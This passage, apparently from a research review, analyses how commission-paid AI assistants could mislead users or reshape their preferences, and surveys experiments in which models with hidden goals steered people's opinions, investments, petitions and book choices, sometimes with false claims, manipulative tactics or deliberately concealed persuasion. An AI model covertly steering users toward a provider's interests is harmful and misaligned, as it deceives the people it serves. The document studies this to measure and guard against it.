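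Refunds could have a similar effect on a provider that works for commission. Suppose half of all misled buyers discover the true chance and cancel, and the provider must return the commission on those sales. Misleading someone who wouldn't otherwise buy then earns 1.5 on average, but a lasting change in what they want still earns 3. Better fact-checking would make the preference channel more attractive to the provider. How much this matters depends on how easily an assistant can change people's preferences, which we can't learn from the model.

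### Which preferences to judge by

Learning more about the plan can't settle whether Ben lost 2 or gained 2, because the answer depends on whether we use his old weights or his new ones. That choice also affects what kind of assistant we should want. Dai and Koh find that if we measure the benefit to consumers by what they were originally willing to pay, persuasive advertising achieves nothing that information alone couldn't. If we use what they are willing to pay afterwards, combining information and persuasion does better than using either alone.

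Manipulation can also change prices, so manipulation that harms the person it targets can still help other buyers. In one of Dai and Koh's examples, consumers' original valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a single seller charges 0.5. If the seller can choose precisely whom to persuade and by how much, it raises the valuations of people who wouldn't otherwise pay, and the price rises to about 0.82. A designer acting for consumers would instead persuade some people with low valuations to buy at a low price, which makes it profitable for the seller to cut the price to about 0.27. Some of these buyers pay more than their original valuations, but everyone else pays less, and consumers as a whole gain.

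*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying preferences becomes a fragile standard of welfare once AI systems shape the preferences they observe. It would also ask whether people have meaningful options, understand the relevant consequences, can refuse or leave, and can revise their aims. By this standard, two users with exactly Ben's numbers could deserve different verdicts, for example if only one of them could easily have ended the conversation. This seems closer to how most people would judge the case, but it doesn't produce a number to compare with the provider's 3.

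### Costs to people outside the conversation

Suppose each upgrade also does 1 unit of harm to other people, perhaps because premium users slow the service down for everyone else. Ana and Ben ignore this harm when they decide, and so does the provider. If someone tells both of them the true chance, Ana goes back to basic and the harm from her upgrade ends, but Ben stays on premium and the harm from his continues. Ana's upgrade therefore causes an informational externality and Ben's doesn't, although his harms other people just as much.

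Taxes are a standard remedy for externalities. Korinek and Balwit recommend them for harmful uses of AI where a ban would be excessive, and note that the revenue can go to the people harmed. With a tax of 1 on premium, Ben would pay 11 for features he values at 12, so he would still buy, and the revenue would exactly compensate the others. He would gain 1 by his new weight but lose 3 by his old one, so the tax doesn't settle whether Ben himself was harmed.

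In Korinek and Balwit's terms, an assistant that earns the commission is directly aligned with its provider, because it pursues its operator's goals. Social alignment also takes into account everyone else the assistant affects. Economists can judge it with a social welfare function, which scores each outcome by how well off everyone is. The simplest kind adds up all the gains and losses, as in the table, which assumes that an upgrade costs the seller 6 to supply and so leaves the seller 1 after paying the commission.

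| Who gains or loses | Ana | Ben, by his old weight | Ben, by his new weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Provider | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Seller | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Other people | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +5 |

The total is positive even for Ana, although she pays too much for Premium. The plan is worth 8 to her on average, while supplying it costs the seller 6 and other people 1. But this is a poor defence of misleading her, since the seller could have sold her the plan honestly for 7.50. Korinek and Balwit warn that adding up gains ignores who gets them, and that social welfare functions can leave out ethical considerations that aren't about consequences. A duty not to lie would be one such consideration.

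They also accept that societies rarely agree on how to rank every outcome, so they would align AI systems with the rankings that people do broadly agree on. Most people would probably agree that an assistant shouldn't lie about the odds, which covers Ana's case, but they are less likely to agree on whether Ben's new weight should count. Another difficulty is that an assistant talking to millions of people could change the preferences society is supposed to judge it by.

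The same problem affects an argument for markets. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics says that, under certain conditions, the outcome of a competitive market is efficient, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. The usual version takes people's preferences as given. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates the theorem for an economy with advanced AI and makes this assumption explicit. Nobody may manipulate another person's beliefs, or how that person forms preferences, unless prices compensate for it or institutions govern it. If a firm breaks this condition, supply may still equal demand, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the outcome is efficient, though it still could be.

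Perrier suggests, among other remedies, a corrective price that reflects the manipulation's effect on the person's welfare. The provider would pay 2 for misleading Ana. It would also pay 2 for changing Ben's weight if we judge by his old weight, but would receive 2 if we judge by his new one. Perrier argues that satisfying a preference someone else induced isn't equivalent to satisfying one a person formed for themselves. That is a reason not to credit Ben with the full gain of 2, but it doesn't establish how much gain to count instead. And if Hayek was right that people learn most of their wants from others, few preferences are entirely self-formed.

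Perrier's other *Post-AGI Economies* paper (2026), a sequel on the second welfare theorem, draws a narrower boundary. It doesn't count a change as manipulation if it comes from the person's own learning or from public information. It also treats a change as harmless, for the purposes of the theorem, if the person still likes what they have at least as much as anything else they can afford. By this test, raising a user's weight from 20 to 24 would be harmless, because 0.4 × 24 is 9.6 and the user stays on basic, but raising it to 30 would not.

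According to the sequel, this kind of manipulation differs from a classical externality because it changes the preferences we use to evaluate welfare. Factory smoke may dirty a neighbour's washing, but it doesn't change how much the neighbour cares about clean clothes, so we can ask the neighbour how bad the damage is. Ben's answer to the same question would depend on whether we asked him before or after the conversation.

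### Where the assumptions matter

The premium-plan model covers one conversation. Over many conversations, a provider might worry that false claims would lose it users' trust. The language model in *The Confidence Game* bluffed more when its instructions gave less weight to future fees, which suggests that reputation can restrain false claims somewhat. Reputation would do less to restrain changes in preferences, because Ben is satisfied and has no failure to complain about. If his new preference weight lasts, it could also affect his later purchases and keep imposing costs on other people.

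The model also fixes the price, which makes sense for a single user but not for a whole market. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses AI systems that shop for people and imperfectly reflect what they want. It treats the gap as if the people had made mistakes, which fits Ana better than Ben. In a large market, such mistakes don't distort prices if they are independent and average to zero. A commission pushes every user in the same direction, so its effects wouldn't average out. The price could rise, even for people who never asked the assistant.

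Answers can also affect people by making a task easier, without misinforming anyone or changing what they want. In another example from *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, a professor can put effort into writing a strong recommendation letter for either a strong student or a typical one. The employer can't tell the students apart, but takes the effort as a sign of quality. When an AI assistant cuts the effort needed for a strong letter from 4 to 1, the employer trusts such letters less. A strong student's chance of getting the job falls from 2/3 to 1/6, and the professor is worse off as well.

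The most questionable assumption is that the two channels are separate. In the earlier example, the user ended up with an estimate of 0.5 and a weight of 24, which raised the value of the features from 8 to 12. If we change the belief first, it adds 2 (from 8 to 10) and the preference adds another 2. If we change the preference first, it adds only 1.6 (from 8 to 9.6) and the belief adds 2.4. Each channel's contribution therefore depends on which one we count first, even though we know all the numbers.

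In real conversations, a change in what users believe can also change what they want. Ben might care more about the features because the assistant told him that all his colleagues use them. If that is false, correcting it could bring the weight he puts on the features back down to 20, and he would cancel as Ana did. What people want can also affect what they come to believe, as in Egorov and Sonin's model.

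## Whether conversations with AI change values or only beliefs

Correcting a false statement could bring Ben's weight back down to 20, so we can't tell whether an assistant has changed what he wants unless we also know what he believes. Experiments on AI persuasion rarely measure both wants and beliefs. In most of them, people rate their support for a policy or a candidate before and after talking to a chatbot. Like the 12 that Ana and Ben both expected from the premium plan, this rating combines what people think a policy would do with how much they care about that, so a change in either can change the rating.

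### What would count as evidence

Suppose a chatbot persuades someone to support a tax on sugary drinks. Before and after the conversation, researchers could ask the person how many cases of diabetes the tax would prevent, and how high a tax they would accept if it were certain to prevent 1,000 cases. If only the estimate rises, the chatbot has changed a belief. If only the acceptable tax rises, the chatbot has probably changed a preference, though it may instead have changed a belief that nobody asked about, such as how unpleasant diabetes is.

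Researchers could also correct the facts afterwards, the test that separated Ana from Ben. But someone who still supports the tax may not have believed the correction, so researchers would have to ask for their estimate again. Researchers also can't use this test if everything the chatbot said was true, because there would be nothing to correct.

How long an effect lasts doesn't by itself show whether a conversation changed someone's values or only their beliefs. A passing mood or a wish to please the chatbot would probably fade within days, so an effect that lasts for weeks is likely to be something else, but it could still be a change in belief. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) note in *Just the Facts* that when conversations with AI made people doubt conspiracy theories, the effect was still there two months later. This was a clear change in belief, because it concerned what had happened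 in the world.

Most researchers have used a simpler method. They tell some chatbots to argue with facts and others to argue without them, then compare how much people's views change.

### Factual claims and political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind. In these experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for about nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers told each model which side to argue for and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

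Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6, the most of any strategy. Some well-known psychological techniques, including moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values), did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model information about the participant added only about 0.4 points.

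The researchers also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim went with 0.3 more points of persuasion. They estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among models that developers had trained for general use. The link is less certain than these percentages make it look. Across the eight strategies, the average correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the data were compatible with anything from 0.05 to 0.99. A model that cites a lot of evidence may also sound more expert, which could itself persuade people.

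Many of the models' claims were false, especially when the models were most persuasive. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made accurate claims 78% of the time under other strategies but only 62% of the time when told to use information. However, the falsehoods don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make things up, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real information. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

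If persuasion works through information and listeners can't check what they hear, false claims should work about as well as true ones. Ana would also have bought premium if the figure of 0.6 had been true. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, adds in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims can also mislead when a chatbot leaves others out.

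Rand also worked on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), in which people talked to an AI model that supported one of the two leading candidates in their country's election. The 2,306 participants in the United States, 1,530 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In the American experiment, about six minutes with a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*).

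In Canada and Poland, the researchers told some models not to use facts. The results mostly suggest that facts mattered, but not on every measure.

| Candidate the AI supported | What the researchers measured | Change when the AI used facts | Change when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre Poilievre (Canada) | Percentage who would vote for him | +7.2 | +2.5 |
| Karol Nawrocki (Poland) | Preference for him, from 0 to 100 | +5.2 | +0.4 (not significant) |

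People who already supported Nawrocki moved 3.3 points towards his opponent after talking to a pro-Nawrocki model that avoided facts. But avoiding facts made no significant difference to how many Canadians would vote for Poilievre's opponent, Mark Carney, or to how Polish participants said they would vote.

Lin and colleagues also asked Polish participants how they felt about each candidate's voters, which is probably closer to a preference than voting intention is. People felt 4.5 to 5.1 points warmer towards a candidate's voters after talking to a model that supported that candidate than after talking to one that supported the opponent. Removing facts didn't significantly reduce this difference, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that warmth works differently from voting. In the American experiment, the conversations had no detectable effect on feelings towards Democrats or Republicans.

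About a third of the effect on American voters remained more than a month later. It lasted about as well among people who remembered nothing about the conversation as among those who remembered something. This makes it harder to use corrections to test whether a conversation changed values or only beliefs. People often keep a conclusion after forgetting the evidence for it, so telling them later that one claim was false might not change their minds, even if the conversation had changed only their beliefs.

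Nature published the referees' reports under the paper's earlier title, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025). One referee asked whether the statement that Trump managed the pandemic effectively is a factual claim or a subjective argument that nobody can check. It seems to be some of each. Someone who accepts it may have learned what Trump did, or may have adopted a different standard for effectiveness.

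A chatbot that gives someone twenty figures about hospital waiting times also keeps them thinking about waiting times for nine minutes. In Dietrich and List's model, that attention alone could change a preference. These experiments are therefore good evidence that factual content persuades people, but weaker evidence that it does so only by changing their beliefs. To show the latter, the researchers would have needed to ask participants what they believed about waiting times.

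### Removing one ingredient at a time

Costello, Pennycook and Rand measured a simpler outcome. In their study, 2,193 American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI model summarized each description in a single statement, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The AI then argued against the statement, and participants rated it again. The researchers changed one feature of this procedure at a time.

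| What participants got | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform and not to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Warning that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
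| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Only removing evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The 3.8 points that remained may overstate what the AI achieved without them, since belief fell by 1.4 points among people who talked about something unrelated. The AI also continued to tell participants that their theory was false.

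The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect, so friendliness or the AI's apparent neutrality could still have a smaller effect. Costello and colleagues also acknowledge that their instruction removed several things at once, including facts, sources and precise detail.

The short replies contained about a third fewer claims than the standard ones and worked at least as well. This seems to conflict with the political experiments, where persuasion increased with the number of claims. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may need the right evidence more than a lot of it. Someone who thinks the Moon landing was faked because the flag seemed to wave may only need to hear that a rod along the top held it out. Political opinions usually have less specific support, so a longer list of claims may be more likely to include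 something that matters to the listener.

Participants who said they had often heard arguments against their theory changed their views about as much as the others. This doesn't seem to fit DellaVigna and Gentzkow's prediction that belief-based persuasion has less effect on well-informed people. But these participants may never have come across the particular evidence the AI gave them, and the researchers didn't measure whether they had.

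These are the clearest results on how AI changes beliefs, but they reveal little about preferences because the only outcome measured was a belief. When the AI couldn't use evidence, it often asked participants to think about the people affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. This might have made participants care more about the victims' families without making the theory seem less likely, and the belief rating would not have captured that change.

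The results are also a reason not to assume that a correction removes a false belief. After a standard conversation in the first experiment, with evidence chosen to answer their own reasons, participants still rated their theory at 69.6 on average. If someone kept a political opinion after a correction that worked no better than this, the false belief might still be supporting the opinion.

### Stricter and more lenient moral judgments

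Moral judgments seem a more promising place to look for changes in what people value. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong and showed each one eight one-sentence descriptions of bad behaviour. In one, a judge takes a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant. Participants rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved.

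After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without disclosing this aim. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and in a random direction if it was exactly 5. In the four control rounds, a chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats. Participants rated each act again immediately afterwards, and 47 of them rated the acts once more 14 to 16 days later.

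| What the chatbot did | People | Rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter judgment | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Argued for a more lenient judgment | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Talked about something neutral | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues report these changes as Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference by how much the ratings vary. By convention, 0.8 is large. Comparing people's ratings with their own earlier ratings gave a *d* of 1.58 for stricter judgments straight afterwards and more than 2 at the follow-up two weeks later. For more lenient judgments, *d* was 0.83 and then 1.05. When the researchers compared the percentage change in the persuasive rounds with the change in the control rounds, *d* was much smaller, at 0.18 straight afterwards and 0.41 at the follow-up.

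The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but people may give less extreme ratings after thinking about any case for five minutes. The control conversations were about dogs and cats, so they can't rule this out. A chatbot that discussed the judge's behaviour without taking a side would have been a better control.

The evidence that the effect lasted is also weaker than it looks. An unusually high or low rating tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, even if nobody tries to change the person's mind. The average for the control rounds barely moved, but it combined high ratings, which later fell, with low ratings, which tended to rise. Among acts that people had rated above 5, the control ratings fell significantly between the end of the session and the follow-up, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues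 take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but it also means the gap between the persuaded and control ratings had narrowed.

Even if the chatbot did change people's judgments, it may have changed only their beliefs about the facts. A single sentence about a judge leaves a lot out, so how wrong the judge seems depends on how likely someone thinks it is that the friendship will affect the verdict, and on how much they object if it does. These two factors play the same roles as *p* and *w* in Ben's purchase.

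The chatbot's instructions make this explanation quite plausible. To make people stricter, it was supposed to bring up foreseeable harm, lasting consequences and neglected alternatives. To make them more lenient, it was supposed to mention motives, pressure from the situation and ways to put things right. A participant who had never wondered whether another judge was available might start to, and might then see the man differently without caring any more or less about fair trials.

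The punishment ratings don't show whether the conversations changed values or only beliefs, because people would presumably want a harsher punishment whether they had come to see an act as more harmful or to care more about the harm. The ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction straight after the conversation, but on the overall measure the effect had disappeared two weeks later. Teng and colleagues point out that they told the chatbot to target immorality, not punishment, and that psychologists treat the two judgments as distinct. Still, a change that hardly affects what people think should happen to wrongdoers seems smaller than a change in "moral values".

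In a follow-up experiment, researchers could list all the relevant facts, including whether another judge was available, and ask participants what else they had assumed. They could also add new cases, since participants in the actual experiment rated the same eight acts every time. Someone who has come to care more about impartiality should judge a biased referee more harshly, even if the conversation never mentioned sport.

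### Petitions and what people say they learned

An action can also reveal a preference that a rating doesn't. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

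Compared with a control group that talked to an AI about a neutral topic, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. They were also more likely to give money to the organisation rather than to an alternative charity, by 11.3 points in the first experiment and 6.1 points in the second.

The researchers also asked participants how much they had learned from the conversation. They compared each group's average answer with how much the AI had changed the group's support for the petition and the share of its members who signed. The first experiment had 15 groups, each with a different combination of AI model and type of conversation. The second had eight, each with a different persuasive strategy.

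| | Correlation between learning and support | Correlation between learning and signing |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 0.87 | −0.15 |
| Second experiment | 0.85 | −0.16 |

Groups that said they had learned more also changed their opinions more, as we would expect from the earlier political experiments, but they were not more likely to sign. In the second experiment, presenting facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures.

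Information may change behaviour as well as opinions, since telling people facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points. The most successful strategy, which let the AI combine all the others, raised it by 23.7. Most of the effect appeared whichever strategy the AI used, and the correlations concern only the differences between groups. With eight groups, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a moderate link. The correlations also do not show whether the people who learned more were the ones who signed.

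Even if something other than learning led people to sign, it may not have been a new preference. The effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the petition, while opinions shifted mainly among those who didn't. Someone who already wants fewer nuclear weapons may only need an opportunity to act. One of the more successful strategies helped participants plan when, where and how they would sign, and raised signing by 21.2 points. Such help resembles a cut in the price of the premium plan, which could lead a user to buy without any change in *p* or *w*.

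Social pressure is another possibility. In one strategy, the AI got participants to agree to a shared value, then state an intention, then make a pledge, so that refusing to sign would look inconsistent. This raised signing by 20.6 points. Another strategy encouraged participants to see themselves as people who act on their values. Some participants may have signed because refusing was awkward, like the Chicago households that gave to charity collectors they would rather have avoided. These participants may care no more about the cause than before.

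Pressure is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because strategies that relied on facts did nearly as well. Participants could also leave the petition page at any point, which is easier than turning someone away at the door. But they were being paid to take part and may have wanted to please the researchers. Researchers could test for pressure by contacting participants a week later and letting them withdraw their signatures privately. People who signed under pressure should be more likely to withdraw than people who had come to care more about the cause.

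### How close the experiments come

The petition experiments come closest to separating changes in values from changes in beliefs. Hackenburg and colleagues measured learning, opinions and behaviour in the same people, and randomly chose which participants got facts about the issue. But saying you learned something is different from having a new belief. A participant might learn a lot about pig farming and still expect the petition to achieve nothing, or pick up a false figure without noticing. They also didn't ask how much people cared about a given amount of suffering, correct any facts, or check opinions again weeks later.

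In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants after every message from GPT-5 how much they agreed with a claim. About half hardly changed their answers. The rest changed theirs a lot early in the conversation and then moved partway back, which a single rating at the end would not have shown.

In one part of the project, 76 people also rated the beliefs that supported a claim. For the claim that social media make people stupid, for example, a supporting belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. These ratings show whether people's reasons changed along with their conclusion. But Moore and colleagues used only one claim, and they collected the ratings to check how realistically a computer model could imitate people. Claims about the effects of social media are also mostly about facts,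 so even complete ratings of the supporting beliefs wouldn't reveal what people want.

Another 106 participants discussed a decision from their own lives, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one, but the researchers measured only overall agreement. If they combined the two methods, they could ask how stressful the person expects each job to be, what the person expects each to pay, and how large a pay cut the person would accept for a given reduction in stress. If the acceptable pay cut rose after the conversation while the expectations stayed the same, the researchers could give the person accurate information about both jobs and ask again, immediately and a month later. If the person would still accept the larger cut, and a comparison group that had discussed the same decision with a neutral chatbot would not, it would be hard to explain the change by information alone.

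## Whether AI can steer choices against users' interests

Experiments on political persuasion reveal little about harm, because someone who signs a petition or changes their vote after talking to a chatbot isn't obviously worse off. Other researchers have given an AI model a goal that may conflict with the user's, usually without telling the user, and measured how often people made the choice the model was steering them toward. The model is then in the same position as an assistant whose provider earns a commission when users buy the premium plan.

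Researchers can measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) or how far it changes what people think and do (its efficacy). Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They tested the company's model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India.

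### Slanted conversations and slanted cards

Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then gave their opinion again. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of roughly equal size:

- **Explicit steering:** people talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering:** people talked to a model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. The researchers told it not to deceive anyone or make things up.
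- **No AI:** people turned over information cards that favoured one side.

In the policy studies, the model argued for or against a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Participants could then sign a petition and donate part of a small bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the US, between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and invest some bonus money in the mix they had chosen. In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers invented the funds, the supplements and the campaign groups.

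An opinion counted as stronger if someone who started neutral or on the model's side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. People who started on the other side counted as switching if they crossed the midpoint. The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome, and an asterisk marks a significant difference from the cards.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
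|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Opinion became stronger | 56* | 55* | 47 |
| Switched sides | 49* | 46* | 31 |
| Signed a petition | 40* | 39* | 34 |
| Donated | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Opinion became stronger | 49* | 42* | 17 |
| Switched sides | 65* | 62* | 35 |
| Asked for an adviser | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Invested the bonus | 62* | 60* | 52 |
| **Health** | | | |
| Opinion became stronger | 59 | 50* | 58 |
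| Switched sides | 55* | 41 | 46 |
| Asked for an adviser | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Paid for a trial | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. But the finance cards strengthened very few opinions, which made the AI look more effective there by comparison. With explicit steering, the AI strengthened a larger share of opinions in health (59%) than in finance (49%). Its advantage over the cards was small in health because the health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were persuasive themselves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility and also suggest that the AI's built-in caution about health may have made it duller to talk to. With non-explicit steering, people rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in public policy.

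The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows only what a slanted conversation adds to slanted reading. One-sided advice could have a larger effect when compared with balanced advice.

The petition results also need careful interpretation. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final opinion, and a signature counted only if it supported the model's side. Moving more people to that side would therefore produce more signatures even if the AI made nobody more willing to sign a petition.

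The share of participants with each outcome differed significantly between India and either the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and between the UK and the US in 5 of 12. In health, for example, Indian participants were more likely to ask for an adviser or pay for a trial, but less likely to have strengthened their opinions. Because these comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with those who read the cards, they don't show whether AI is more persuasive in one country than another.

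The finance results probably reflect changes in what people believed more than in what they wanted. The researchers had asked participants to divide the money to make the most profit over five years, which largely set their goal in advance. A participant who then moved money to the risky fund had probably come to expect more profit from it. The choice between supplements is harder to interpret, because someone could switch after learning about side effects or after coming to care less about them.

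The experiment also wasn't designed to show that anyone made a worse choice. The researchers had the model push people in either direction, and neither fund was clearly bad. They call manipulation harmful because of how it affects a person's reasoning, whatever the person chooses.

### Why more tactics didn't bring more success

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check every response in the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses with explicit steering and 8.8% of those with non-explicit steering. Yet the two versions had almost the same effect on people's opinions about policy, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant.

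The simplest explanation is that most of the persuasion came from ordinary arguments. Both versions argued for the same kinds of conclusion, and the researchers counted everyone who shifted, whatever the cause. If facts and reasons account for most of an AI's persuasiveness, as the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, guilt or fear may have added little.

The tactics also differed in how they related to success. People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it maligned a group of people or cast doubt on other sources of information. Because a simple count of tactics mixes these opposite patterns, it predicts very little.

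These correlations don't show that appeals to fear backfire. A model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting, which would make the tactic look useless even if it helped slightly. The researchers also tested many correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance. Errors in counting would also hide a real relationship. The language model that did the counting agreed with experts on 95% of clear cases but with human raters on only 57% of a harder set.

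Explicit steering did strengthen more opinions than non-explicit steering in the finance and health studies, and it got more people to switch supplements. The extra tactics may have caused this, but the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations. Alternatively, the rule against deception in non-explicit steering may have made it less effective.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between tactics and results. In the study, 1,035 people in the US and UK asked GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In some conversations, the model had a hidden harmful incentive, such as serving a company's commercial interests or making the user dependent on AI. In others, it had a hidden incentive meant to benefit people, or none. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0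 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

Shen and colleagues then scored the conversations in nine ways, using existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the scores had no significant correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict each person's final rating, with a correlation of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual changes. A company that wants to know whether its assistant is changing people's minds should therefore measure belief change directly, because a count of suspicious phrases could mislead it.

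A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone would move towards the belief it favoured. If half of the other participants had moved that way, for instance, about two-thirds of those whose AI had a harmful incentive would have. This is a better measure of steering than the average change in belief of almost 16 points, which counts movement in either direction and includes conversations with no hidden incentive.

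However, moving towards one of these beliefs isn't always a loss. For example, it's true for at least some people that AI can provide emotional or mental health support. Participants also weren't asked to make a choice, so the results show that hidden incentives can affect beliefs, but not that people acted on those beliefs.

### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the experiments most like the premium-plan example, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books in the US to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. A randomly chosen fifth of the books each person saw were "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

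The researchers also asked whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were actually sponsored. Anyone who hadn't noticed a bias scored zero.

| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
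| AI told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Talking to an AI instead of using a search page did not by itself significantly change how often people picked one, but instructing the AI to persuade them made a very large difference. The five models did not differ significantly from each other.

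The models did much of this by making the other books sound less appealing. Sponsored books got descriptions that were 67 words longer on average. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the AI attached warnings to the alternatives or described them briefly and flatly. Outright false praise was rare. These links between descriptions and choices are only correlations, since the models chose their own methods, but they help explain why counting tactics can miss so much. A dull description of a good book doesn't appeal to fear or guilt, and none of DeepMind's eight tactics covers it. It is closer to the selective evidence of Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor.

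With labels and a warning, more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book. The drop of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4. Salvi and colleagues tested the labels in a second experiment, a few weeks after the first and with new participants, so differences between the two groups could have affected the comparison. The results are good evidence that labels don't solve the problem, but labels may still have some effect.

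When the researchers told the AI to hide its persuasion, it sold a third fewer sponsored books than when it persuaded openly, and the detection score fell by about half. A company paid a commission on each sale would therefore earn less by hiding the persuasion, unless being noticed would drive away enough customers.

Most people failed to detect the persuasion because they never suspected it. When the AI was simply told to persuade, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, but those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured. The low score with labels is more surprising, since the labels showed which books were being promoted. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have felt that labelled promotion wasn't bias.

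### The book or a dollar

After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups. It was 4.6 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the persuasive AI than among those who had used the search page, but none of the differences between groups was significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the AI created genuine conviction, arguing that more people would have taken the money if they had only gone along with its suggestions.

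But the result doesn't show that the AI changed how much anyone valued a book. Suppose a reader would value one thriller at $1.50 and another at $1.40, and the AI talks up the second. The reader might choose the second because the AI has led them to value it at $3. Or they might still value it at $1.40 but overlook the first because its description was dull. In both cases the reader keeps the book, because it is worth more than $1 to them.

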